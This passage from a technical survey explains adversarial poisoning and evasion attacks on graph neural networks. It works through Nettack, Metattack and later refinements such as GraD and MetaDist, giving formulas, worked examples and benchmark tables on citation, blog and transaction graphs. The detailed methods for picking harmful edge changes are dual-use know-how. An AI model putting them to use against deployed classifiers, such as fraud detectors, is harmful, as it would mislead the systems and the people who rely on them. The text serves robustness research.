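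Feature changes are easier to score because the loss is linear in $X$ for any fixed wrong class. Let $c$ be the wrong class with the highest score at the moment. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ changes the loss by

$$\Upsilon_{ui} = [\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}\,(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}),$$

and deleting the word changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The first factor is the weight of paper $u$ in the target's prediction, and the second is how much more the word counts toward the wrong class than toward the right one. Nettack adds only words with a positive $\Upsilon_{ui}$ and deletes only words with a negative one. If a third class overtakes $c$ after the change, the true loss is even higher than the computed one.

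### A worked example

An example graph has two separate triangles, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 in class A and nodes 4, 5 and 6 in class B. Each node's only feature is its class, and $W$ is the identity matrix, so every node contributes one vote for its own class. The attacker targets node 1 and may change only that node's links. There is no degree test.

At the start, every node has two links and $\tilde{d} = 3$. In the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$, nodes 1, 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1/3 and the rest have a weight of 0. The score is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so the loss is −1.000.

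Suppose the attacker adds the link 1–4, which raises $\tilde{d}$ to 4 for both nodes. For node 2, the sum $T_{12}$ was 1 before the change, with 1/3 from each node of the triangle. Node 1's contribution falls to 1/4, so the sum is now 11/12. Dividing by $\sqrt{4 \cdot 3}$ gives a new weight of 0.2646. Node 3 has the same weight, and node 1 itself has 0.2917, so class A now scores 0.821. Node 4 now has a weight of 0.1250, and its neighbours 5 and 6 have 0.0722 each, so class B scores 0.269. The loss is 0.269 − 0.821 = −0.552.

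The nodes within each triangle are interchangeable at the start, so each step involves comparing two kinds of change. A step could also undo an earlier change, but that never helps here.

| Step | Loss after adding a link to class B | Loss after deleting a link to class A | Nettack's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.552 | −0.924 | add 1–4 |
| 2 | −0.279 | −0.329 | add 1–5 |
| 3 | −0.095 | −0.038 | delete 1–2 |
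| 4 | +0.137 | +0.370 | delete 1–3 |

After four changes, the usual budget of $d + 2$ for a node with $d = 2$ links, the surrogate puts node 1 in class B. No other combination of up to four changes gives a higher loss.

With a budget of three, however, the search would have failed. It would have stopped at −0.038, with node 1 still classified correctly, although adding edge 1–4 and deleting 1–2 and 1–3 would have reached +0.094. Nettack misses this combination because it chooses each change only by its immediate effect.

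If the attacker could also edit features, the best feature change at the first step would be to delete node 1's feature or give it the feature of class B. Either would raise the loss only to −0.667, less than a link to node 4 does. An influencer attack in which the attacker controls only node 2 is weaker still. The best first step is to link node 2 to a node of class B, which gives a loss of −0.804. That node is then two hops from the target and has a weight of only 0.0722.

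### Why gradients mislead

A common shortcut is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of $A$ and pick the largest. This treats a link as a continuous value and assumes that the slope of the loss at 0 stays the same all the way to 1. The slides by Zügner and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a curve that bends away from its tangent.

In the worked example, this error leads to a wrong choice at the third step, where the loss is −0.279. Extrapolating from the gradient, an attacker would expect adding edge 1–6 to raise the loss to +0.053, enough for a misclassification, and deleting edge 1–2 to raise it to −0.104, and so would add 1–6. Adding 1–6 actually raises the loss to −0.095, while deleting 1–2 raises it to −0.038, so the deletion is better, but neither change is enough for a misclassification.

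The gradient overestimates the new link's weight because it doesn't account for how the link changes the degrees. At the start of the third step, nodes 1 and 6 have $\tilde{d} = 5$ and $\tilde{d} = 3$, so the gradient uses a weight of $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26, for a link between them. Adding the link raises both degrees by one, so its actual weight is $1/\sqrt{24}$, about 0.20.

Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients for entries of a real adjacency matrix with the actual changes in loss. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in two of the plotted cases it had the wrong sign. Jin and colleagues likewise warn that gradients can fail on graphs because the data are discrete. The linear surrogate avoids this problem because the exact loss after a change can be computed quickly.

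### Running time

The running time is

$$O\big(\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot th_{v_0} + D)\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attacker nodes, $D$ the number of features and $th_{v_0}$ the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood. In a direct attack on Cora-ML, each step compares up to 2,809 links and 2,879 words. An average paper has a budget of about eight changes, so the search scores some 45,000 candidates. At the four seconds per training run assumed earlier, retraining the victim for each candidate would take about two days for a single target.

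Zügner and colleagues found in experiments that the running time grew linearly with the number of link changes and the number of attacker nodes, as the formula predicts. They scored candidates one after another but note that the scoring is easy to run in parallel.

The attack is still slow on large graphs, because every step goes through all $N$ nodes for each attacker node. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* reports that Nettack could run on only one of its four graphs, a Facebook network, and that the paper's own attack was faster by orders of magnitude. Time and memory also rise sharply when the attacker can use any node. Zügner and Günnemann put both at $O(N^3)$ for this version, and of the three standard test graphs they could run it only on Citeseer, the sparsest.

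### Results on the surrogate

Zügner and colleagues first tested the attack on the surrogate itself, using Cora-ML. Changing links raised the loss more than changing features did, as in the worked example, and changing both worked best. The combined attack needed about three changes on average before the surrogate misclassified the target. Influencer attacks also succeeded but took more changes.

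This is weak evidence about the victim, because the search optimised exactly this loss. The important test is whether the same changes fool a model that uses ReLU and was trained on the changed graph.

### Results after retraining

For that test, they drew five random splits of each graph into labelled and unlabelled nodes. In every split they chose 40 targets from the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. They attacked each target separately with a budget of $d + 2$ and then trained each victim ten times on the changed graph.

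Nettack was tested on three victim models. The first was the ordinary GCN, and the second was the Column Network, another graph neural network that passes information along the links. The third was DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from the links alone, and a logistic regression then classifies the vectors. Because DeepWalk ignores features, the attacks on it changed only links.

The Nettack paper compares its method with two simpler direct attacks. The gradient attack (the fast gradient sign method, adapted to keep the links at 0 or 1) changes the target's links according to the gradient. The random attack adds links from the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained victim model still classified correctly, as reported on the paper's conference poster.

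| Graph | Victim | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 82% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 84% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 71% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 76% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
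| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 92% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

The results are below 100% even on the clean graph because the victim models differ from the surrogate used to pick the targets, and a quarter of the targets were already borderline cases.

The published versions of this table disagree in places. The original paper swaps the clean results for the Column Network and DeepWalk, but the authors' slides confirm the poster's order for Cora-ML. For the Column Network on the clean PolBlogs graph, the 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues gives 82% instead of 63%. The higher figure seems more plausible, since Zügner and Günnemann measured about 92% accuracy for the same model over all unlabelled nodes of that graph. If it is right, the attacks on that model did more damage than the table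 suggests. The summary also gives slightly different figures for some influencer attacks, such as 64% instead of 67% for the GCN on Cora-ML.

On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly after the random attack, but only 1% after Nettack. The random attack has the same budget and uses the true classes to pick its links, so most of Nettack's damage comes from which changes it chooses. By the simple count in the previous section, $d + 2$ links to other classes can outweigh all of a node's original neighbours. The GCN still resists many of these random links, perhaps because the added neighbours often belong to several classes, so no single wrong class outweighs the true one. PolBlogs has only two classes, so the added neighbours all belong to the same wrong class, and the random attack alone reduced the GCN's accuracy on the targets to 36%.

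Despite its errors, the gradient attack came close to Nettack on the two citation graphs. Against the GCN on Cora-ML, the difference was two percentage points, although Nettack could also change words. The comparison on DeepWalk is fairer because both attacks changed only links, and the results there were 2% for Nettack and 10% for the gradient attack. The gap was widest on PolBlogs, where the gradient attack did less damage to the GCN than random links did, so Nettack's exact scores help most on that graph.

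Influencer attacks are much weaker. On Cora-ML, Nettack working through five neighbours of the target did slightly less damage to the GCN than random links attached directly to the target. On PolBlogs it hardly affected DeepWalk (92% before, 91% after), probably because most blogs have so many links that each neighbour contributes little. Attacking through hijacked accounts can therefore work on sparse graphs, but it usually fails.

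### Transfer to other models

All these results involve transfer between models, since even the GCN differs from the linear surrogate. The attack also works on DeepWalk, which has no graph convolutions and learns without labels. Zügner and colleagues find this most remarkable, but DeepWalk uses only links, so it has no other information about a node once the attacker has replaced most of its neighbourhood. The Column Network was the most robust, with 17% of the targets still classified correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs.

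*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* independently tests Nettack on a Facebook graph, using the version that changes only links. It measures the false negative rate, the share of positive nodes that the classifier misses. Nettack was the strongest attack tested against the GCN. Against LINE, another method that learns node vectors from the links, it reached 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the paper's own attack. Nettack therefore transfers to other models, but it outperforms other attacks mainly when the victim resembles its surrogate. It is still among the strongest targeted attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

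### Well-connected targets

Zügner and colleagues also broke down the results by the number of links a target has.

| Links of the target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean graph | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct after Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

Nodes with many links are slightly harder to attack, even though the budget grows with the degree $d$. The difference is much larger in absolute terms than the table suggests, because a budget of $d + 2$ allows 102 changes for a node with 100 links but only three for a node with one link. Each fake connection takes a real attacker effort, so a popular account is far better protected than a new one.

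### Seeing only part of the graph

The attacker in these experiments knows the whole graph. To test a weaker attacker, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only a subgraph of Cora-ML around the target. They added the target's direct neighbours first, then the nodes two hops away, and so on, until the subgraph reached the intended size. They trained the surrogate on this subgraph alone, copied Nettack's changes into the full graph, and trained a GCN on the modified graph.

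A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, about 281 papers, though it needed more changes than with full knowledge. For an influencer attack to succeed, the attacker had to see 75% of the graph and also make more changes.

Seeing only 10% of the nodes is less restrictive than it sounds, because they are the most useful 10%. The surrogate's prediction depends only on nodes within two hops, and for an average paper with five or six links, the 281 visible papers probably include most of those nodes. The attacker mainly loses a choice of distant papers to link to and some of the labels for training the surrogate. The experiment fits an attacker who has explored the target's surroundings. It does not show how well Nettack would do with a random 10% of the nodes, or with scattered missing links, as in data scraped from a social network.

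### Training as an afterthought

Nettack is meant to find the graph that most damages a victim trained on it. It solves an easier problem instead, searching for the graph that most damages a surrogate with fixed weights. Zügner and Günnemann describe this as a way to "circumvent" the bilevel problem. The search itself is an evasion attack, and they retrain only when they evaluate the result.

Retraining may repair the prediction, since the model can adjust its weights to the false links, but it may also add to the damage. Suppose the attacker links the target to a labelled paper on another topic. The target's words then flow into that paper's representation during training, and the model may learn to associate them with the wrong topic. A search with fixed weights cannot account for this added damage, nor can it avoid links whose effect will disappear after retraining.

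For direct attacks on one node, Nettack loses little by holding the weights fixed when it chooses its changes. Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on the GCN both with the weights from the clean graph and with retraining, and almost every target was still misclassified after retraining. A likely reason is that eight changes are only about 0.1% of the links in Cora-ML, so they barely affect the weights that the model learns from 281 training labels. Since Nettack already fools the GCN on 99% of the targets there, optimising the effect on training could hardly improve the result. Influencer attacks leave more room for improvement because two thirds of them failed, but these experiments don't show how much of that is due to the fixed weights and how much to the difficulty of reaching the target through its neighbours.

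## Lowering accuracy over the whole graph: Metattack

Nettack can keep its surrogate's weights fixed because eight false links hardly affect what a model learns. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy over a whole graph makes several hundred changes, which together can alter the weights used for every prediction. Metattack looks for the changes that most harm training.

### The graph as a hyperparameter

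A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate. One way to choose it is to train the model, measure the loss, and calculate how a slight change in the setting would have changed that loss. This is possible because training by gradient descent is a chain of differentiable steps. Zügner and Günnemann apply this method to the adjacency matrix to find the links that maximize the loss after training, rather than minimize it. They cite a 2017 attack of this kind that worked on simple linear classifiers but had little success against deep networks.

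Suppose the surrogate starts from weights $\theta_0$ and trains for $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

Every step uses the graph, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $A$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Its derivative with respect to the graph, taken through the training steps, is the meta-gradient:

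$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

The first term is the effect of a link on the trained model's predictions. The second is its effect on the weights, calculated step by step back to $\theta_0$ using the formula on the right.

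Metattack uses the linear surrogate from Nettack but puts the softmax back in. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate from new random weights for $T$ steps on the current graph (100 steps in the main experiments).
2. Compute the loss and its meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, since the attacker can only remove that link. The score of a pair is $\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}\,(1 - 2A_{uv})$.
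4. Make the change with the highest score among those that pass the degree test and leave no node without a link.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the budget is spent.

The main text of the Metattack paper has a sign error. It computes the score from the loss the attacker wants to minimise and then picks the highest score, which would help the victim. The algorithm in the appendix has the correct sign.

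A single meta-gradient scores every pair of nodes, so with a budget of 399 changes on Cora-ML, the attack needs only about 40,000 training steps.

### A model with one weight

A small example shows what the second term adds. The model has one weight $w$, the data are one number $a$, and the training loss is $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. Training starts at $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5. The gradient at the start is $a(a \cdot 0 - 1) = -a$, so the trained weight is $w = 0.5a$, which is 0.5 for $a = 1$.

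The attacker wants to raise the test loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. After training, this loss equals $\tfrac12(0.5a - 1)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $0.5\,(0.5a - 1)$, which is $-0.25$ at $a = 1$. The derivative is negative, so the attacker should lower $a$. Treating the trained weight as the constant 0.5 would give a derivative of zero, because $a$ affects the test loss only through training.

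If $a$ is a link, the attacker has to change it fully from 1 to 0. The weight then stays at its starting value, and the test loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5. This increase of 0.375 is larger than the 0.25 that the meta-gradient predicts. The meta-gradient gives the right direction, but it is a linear estimate of a large change, like the simple gradient in the Nettack example.

### Which loss to raise

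The attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their classes. Zügner and Günnemann test two substitutes for this loss. One, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes instead. They argue that a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes too, but acknowledge that an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still generalise poorly.

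Meta-Self also uses the unlabelled nodes, which are already in the graph. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, records its predictions for these nodes, and treats the predictions as true labels when measuring the loss. The surrogate still trains only on the real labels. On Citeseer, more than a quarter of the predicted labels are probably wrong, judging by the error rate of an ordinary GCN, but these errors hardly affect the attack. In a reference experiment where the attacker had the true labels of all nodes, the results were better than Meta-Self's on some graphs and worse on others.

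### Cheaper gradients and the memory limit

An attacker can save time and memory by dropping the second term of the meta-gradient. In this first-order approximation, the attacker trains the surrogate, treats its weights as constants, and takes the gradient with respect to the graph. This approximation gives a gradient of zero in the one-weight example.

The other approximation also treats the weights as constants, but adds up the gradients from every training step instead of using only the last:

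$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t} \Big[\lambda\, \nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(\theta_t, A)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted labels, and $\lambda$ balances the two losses. The sum points to the changes that raised the loss most on average during training. Zügner and Günnemann admit that it has no exact connection to the meta-gradient. In the one-weight example, the sum would still be zero for the test loss. For the training loss it gives −0.25, while the true meta-gradient is −0.5.

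The full method needs memory of order $N^2 + T\cdot|\theta|$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The $N^2$ term is for storing a gradient for every pair of nodes, and the $T\cdot|\theta|$ term is for storing the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle about 20,000 nodes. Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, is close to that limit. A single matrix with an entry for every pair of its nodes takes about 1.6 gigabytes.

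According to the formula, the weights should take up little memory. The surrogate for Pubmed has 1,500 weights, so storing them for 100 steps takes 150,000 numbers, compared with 389 million for the matrix. Even so, the paper reports Pubmed results only for the averaged approximation, with 30 training steps instead of 100. Software that differentiates through training may have to keep other intermediate results from each step that the formula omits. The approximate attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Pubmed from 13.8% to 16.4%. Zügner and Günnemann suggest filtering out unpromising pairs before computing gradients, but leave this for future work.

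### Results with 5% of the edges changed

As with Nettack, the experiments use five random splits of each graph and train each victim ten times per attack. The main comparison is with DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), a method from research on hiding people and communities in social networks. For each change, DICE randomly either removes a link between two nodes of the same class or adds one between nodes of different classes. It uses the true class of every node, including the test nodes, so it has more information than Metattack.

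The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that the retrained GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order approximation | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Nettack on random nodes | – | 31.9% | – |
| Averaged, training labels | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Averaged, both losses | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
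| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

Meta-Self did the most damage of the attacks an outsider could carry out. On Cora-ML it added 7.9 percentage points to the error, compared with 1.4 for DICE, so linking different classes at random explains only a small part of the effect. The first-order approximation barely raised the error, although it uses the same surrogate and greedy search. Most of Metattack's advantage must therefore come from including the training steps.

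The averaged approximation did nearly as well as Meta-Train on Cora-ML and better on Citeseer, but these small differences are not very reliable. Another table in the paper reports results for the same approximations with the same budget, and there the version with both losses reaches 22.5% on Cora-ML instead of 20.7%. The confidence intervals for the two figures do not overlap, so they evidently miss some of the variation between runs.

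On Citeseer, Meta-Self changed only 5% of the edges and made the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that uses the words but not the links, though Citeseer is the sparsest of the three graphs.

The damage depends strongly on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%, which is within the margin of error. With 10% changed, the error was 34.5% under Meta-Self and 37.3% under Meta-Train. Training the surrogate for more steps did not always strengthen the attack. Cutting the steps from 100 to 10 weakened Meta-Self against the GCN on Citeseer and PolBlogs but strengthened it on Cora-ML, where the error rose from 24.5% to 29.7%.

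The attack transferred unevenly to other victim models. With 5% of the edges changed, the Column Network's error rose by 3 to 4 points on the citation graphs and by about 10 points on PolBlogs. DeepWalk's error on PolBlogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes. But on Citeseer, DeepWalk's error rose only from 34.8% to 36.0% even with 10% of the edges changed, while DICE raised it to 41.2%.

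Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who sees only the labelled nodes and some of their neighbours, 30% of all nodes in total. With 10% changes, the GCN's error on Cora-ML was 21.2%, well below the 34.5% that Meta-Self reached with full knowledge. On Citeseer, the GCN's error rose by only 0.2 points, although the Column Network's rose by about 3. A global attacker thus depends much more on seeing the whole graph than a Nettack attacker who targets one node and knows its surroundings.

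### Bad weights or a bad graph

A false link can spoil the weights during training, or distort the trained model's predictions when the model averages over neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann separated these effects by training one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a poisoned copy, then swapping the weights. For this experiment they changed 25% of the edges, five times the usual budget.

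| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Predicting on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | below 0.5 |

The model lost only two points of accuracy when it used clean weights to predict on a graph with about 2,000 changed links, but with poisoned weights it classified barely half the nodes correctly even on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage is therefore in the weights, so deleting the false links after training helps little unless the operator also retrains the model.

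This mechanism differs from Nettack's, which fools a model trained without the false links. It also explains why the first-order approximation fails, because that approximation leaves out the effect on the weights.

The result does not show that a model with clean weights is safe, because Metattack chose these links to damage training, and an attacker who knew that the weights would stay fixed would choose others. The clean model had also trained on the complete clean graph, so some of its apparent robustness may come from memorisation. The experiment covers only one graph and one very large budget, and the split between the two kinds of damage may be less extreme at a budget of 5%.

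### Repairing the meta-gradient

Most later work on this kind of attack keeps Metattack's loop of retraining, scoring and changing one link, but fixes one part of it. For node classification, these papers fix the surrogate, the gradient, the loss or the predicted labels. The approach has also spread to other tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to make a model predict false links. The results below are accuracies after retraining, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

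A surrogate classifier learns to put nodes of the same class close together, and in doing so loses information about how far apart they are in the graph. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient then reflects peculiarities of this one model and transfers poorly to an unknown victim. Their attack, SRLIM, adds a term to the surrogate's training loss that keeps distances between the learned representations consistent with shortest-path distances in the graph.

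**The jump from 0 to 1.** The same group examined the gradient itself in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Their attack, AtkSE, shortlists the 64 links with the largest gradients, then averages each link's gradient over five values between absent and present instead of using only the gradient at the starting point. As they describe it, the surrogate does not retrain at the intermediate values. Averaging therefore corrects the estimate of a link's direct effect, but it would not correct the error in the one-weight example, where the whole effect comes through training.

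AtkSE also tries to reduce noise in the surrogate's gradients. When Liu and colleagues retrained the surrogate 500 times from different random weights, the gradient averaged about 0.007 for one link and 0.004 for another, but the two ranges overlapped. A single run can therefore rank the link with the smaller average first. AtkSE adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from earlier rounds to each new gradient, and averages gradients over five copies of the graph with slight noise added to the features.

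With 5% of the edges changed, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2.1 points more than Meta-Self on Cora, 2.2 on Cora-ML, 0.9 on Citeseer and 4.3 on PolBlogs. Removing any one of the three repairs weakened the attack by at most 1.5 points. EpoAtk, a 2020 attack that sometimes chooses among several candidates by their actual loss instead of taking the one with the largest gradient, did worse than Meta-Self on all four graphs in the same tests, possibly because it was designed for attackers who know the victim model.

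Meta-Self wastes some of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. It measures damage with cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a node's predicted label. The derivative of $\ln p$ is $1/p$ times the derivative of $p$, so a node with $p = 0.1$ gets a factor of 10 and a node with $p = 0.4$ a factor of 2.5. But the first node is already misclassified, and lowering its $p$ further gains nothing. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by replacing $\ln p$ with $p$.

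This small change, called GraD, lowered accuracy more than all of AtkSE's repairs together on three of the four graphs. It reduced GCN accuracy by 4.4 points more than Meta-Self did on Cora, 4.6 on Citeseer and 6.3 on PolBlogs, but only 1.2 on Cora-ML. GraD needs no extra settings and ran slightly faster than Metattack.

**Links at labelled nodes.** In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) found that, of roughly 180 changes Metattack made on Citeseer, an average of 177.5 added or removed an edge between a labelled and an unlabelled node. Only 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes, although such pairs make up about 81% of all pairs when 10% of the nodes are labelled. The researchers attribute this imbalance to the part of the meta-gradient that runs through training, because the surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes.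 When they held the weights fixed, a larger share of the changes were between unlabelled nodes.

Yoon and colleagues regard this bias as a fault because the attack overlooks most of the possible links. Their attack, Metacon, trains the surrogate with an additional contrastive loss, which needs no labels and so includes every node. But the weight-swap experiment suggests that the bias may be part of why Metattack works. If most of the damage comes from bad weights, an attacker should concentrate on links at labelled nodes.

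**Hard and outdated labels.** Meta-Self fixes its predicted labels once, on the clean graph, and treats a prediction with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) addresses both problems with an attack called MetaDist. A "teacher" model, trained first on the clean graph, gives a probability for every class instead of a single label. In each round, a "student" model trains on the poisoned graph, and the attacker looks for the link change that makes the two models' predictions differ most.

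Peng and Xu move the teacher a single step per round, using the student's last training gradient. They don't retrain it fully on the poisoned graph because it would become identical to the student, leaving the attacker nothing to measure. They still update it because an unchanged teacher would have to make predictions on a graph quite unlike its training data.

They measure the disagreement with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c q_c \ln(q_c/p_c)$, where $q$ is the student's prediction and $p$ the teacher's. The next table shows how strongly one node influences the choice of link under three losses. The values are calculated here from their formulas for the gradient with respect to a node's class scores, for two classes and a teacher that is 99% sure of the original class.

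| Student's probability for the original class | Cross-entropy (Metattack) | Probability (GraD) | Reverse divergence (MetaDist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy gives most weight to nodes that are already misclassified, while the other two losses favour nodes near the decision boundary. Peng and Xu argue that their loss, MetaDist, is better than GraD's partly because its gradients are larger. This can't be the whole reason, since multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of links. The shape of the loss matters more. MetaDist keeps pushing a node for some time after it crosses the boundary, and in their experiments the misclassified nodes ended up with high confidence in the wrong class, while GraD left many with confidence between 0.4 and 0.7.

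### How much the repairs gain

Peng and Xu compared most of these attacks, changing 5% of the edges in each case. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained GCN. Metacon has two versions, which use different contrastive losses.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| DICE | 82.4% | 71.6% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Meta-Train | 78.5% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
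| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| AtkSE | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| Metacon-S | 76.8% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| Metacon-D | 76.9% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

MetaDist lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points more than Meta-Self, and by 1.6 to 6.0 points more than the best earlier attack on each graph. Most of the improvement comes from the loss. On Cora, replacing the reverse divergence with the ordinary one gave an accuracy of 75.0%, about the same as with Meta-Self, whereas keeping the teacher fixed gave 68.4%.

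On Cora, two of the earlier repairs, AtkSE and Metacon (in both versions), did less damage than the Meta-Self attack they were supposed to improve. Metacon gained 1 to 4 points on the other graphs, which only weakly supports the view that the concentration on labelled nodes is a serious fault. GraD's gain was confirmed on all four graphs, though it was again small on Cora-ML. The inventors of the winning attack ran these comparisons, and they used each rival's published settings instead of retuning them.

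Results are less clear for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In Peng and Xu's tests, MetaDist reduced the GAT's accuracy on Cora by 5.8 points, compared with 15.5 for the GCN, and its lead over AtkSE on Cora-ML shrank to 0.04 points. Meta-Self had practically no effect on the GAT on Citeseer (73.1%, compared with 73.3% on the clean graph). But in the GraD paper, Liu and colleagues report that the same attack with the same budget reduced a GAT's accuracy on Citeseer from 68.2% to 60.3%. The version of the graph, the split and the training of the victim can evidently affect the results as much as several years of improvements to the attack.

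## Other ways to search for harmful edges

Nettack and Metattack pick one change at a time by its immediate effect, using a surrogate model the attacker has trained. Other attacks learn from the victim model's outputs, replace training with a formula, adjust all links together, or examine only a sample of the possible links. Several of these are evasion attacks, so their reported success rates are weaker evidence about poisoning than they appear.

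### Learning from the victim's answers

At about the same time as Nettack, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, considered an attacker who can query a trained classifier but cannot see its weights or gradients. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. One round goes as follows:

1. Start from the clean graph and a target node.
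2. Pick a node, then a second node. Add the link between them if it is missing, or delete it if it exists.
3. Repeat until the budget is spent.
4. Ask the victim to classify the target. The reward is +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right.

Picking the two ends of a link separately keeps the search small. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes and therefore about 389 million ordered pairs, but two choices among its nodes require only 39,434 scores. The attacker learns two functions that predict the final reward. If $s$ is the current graph together with the target, $Q_2(s,u,v)$ is the expected reward after changing the link between $u$ and $v$, and

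$$Q_1(s,u) = \max_v Q_2(s,u,v)$$

is the best that the attacker can still achieve after picking $u$. Because the attacker learns $Q_1$ as a function of its own, picking $u$ does not require trying every $v$.

Both functions are graph neural networks, which score a node from its surroundings. The attacker uses the same two functions for every target, so it can train them on some nodes and then attack others without further queries.

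The experiment on node classification is much narrower than the method. The attacker may delete one link within two hops of the target but not add any. The victim is a GCN, and the table gives its accuracy on the attacked nodes. The Finance dataset is a graph of one day's transactions on an e-commerce platform, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards as nodes.

| Deleted link | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
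|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Largest gradient (white-box) | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| RL-S2V | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Best of all permitted deletions | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V comes within a percentage point of the best possible result on every graph. Dai and colleagues found that best result by trying every permitted deletion, which an attacker with the same query access could also have done. This test therefore does not involve the search problem that makes attacks on graphs difficult.

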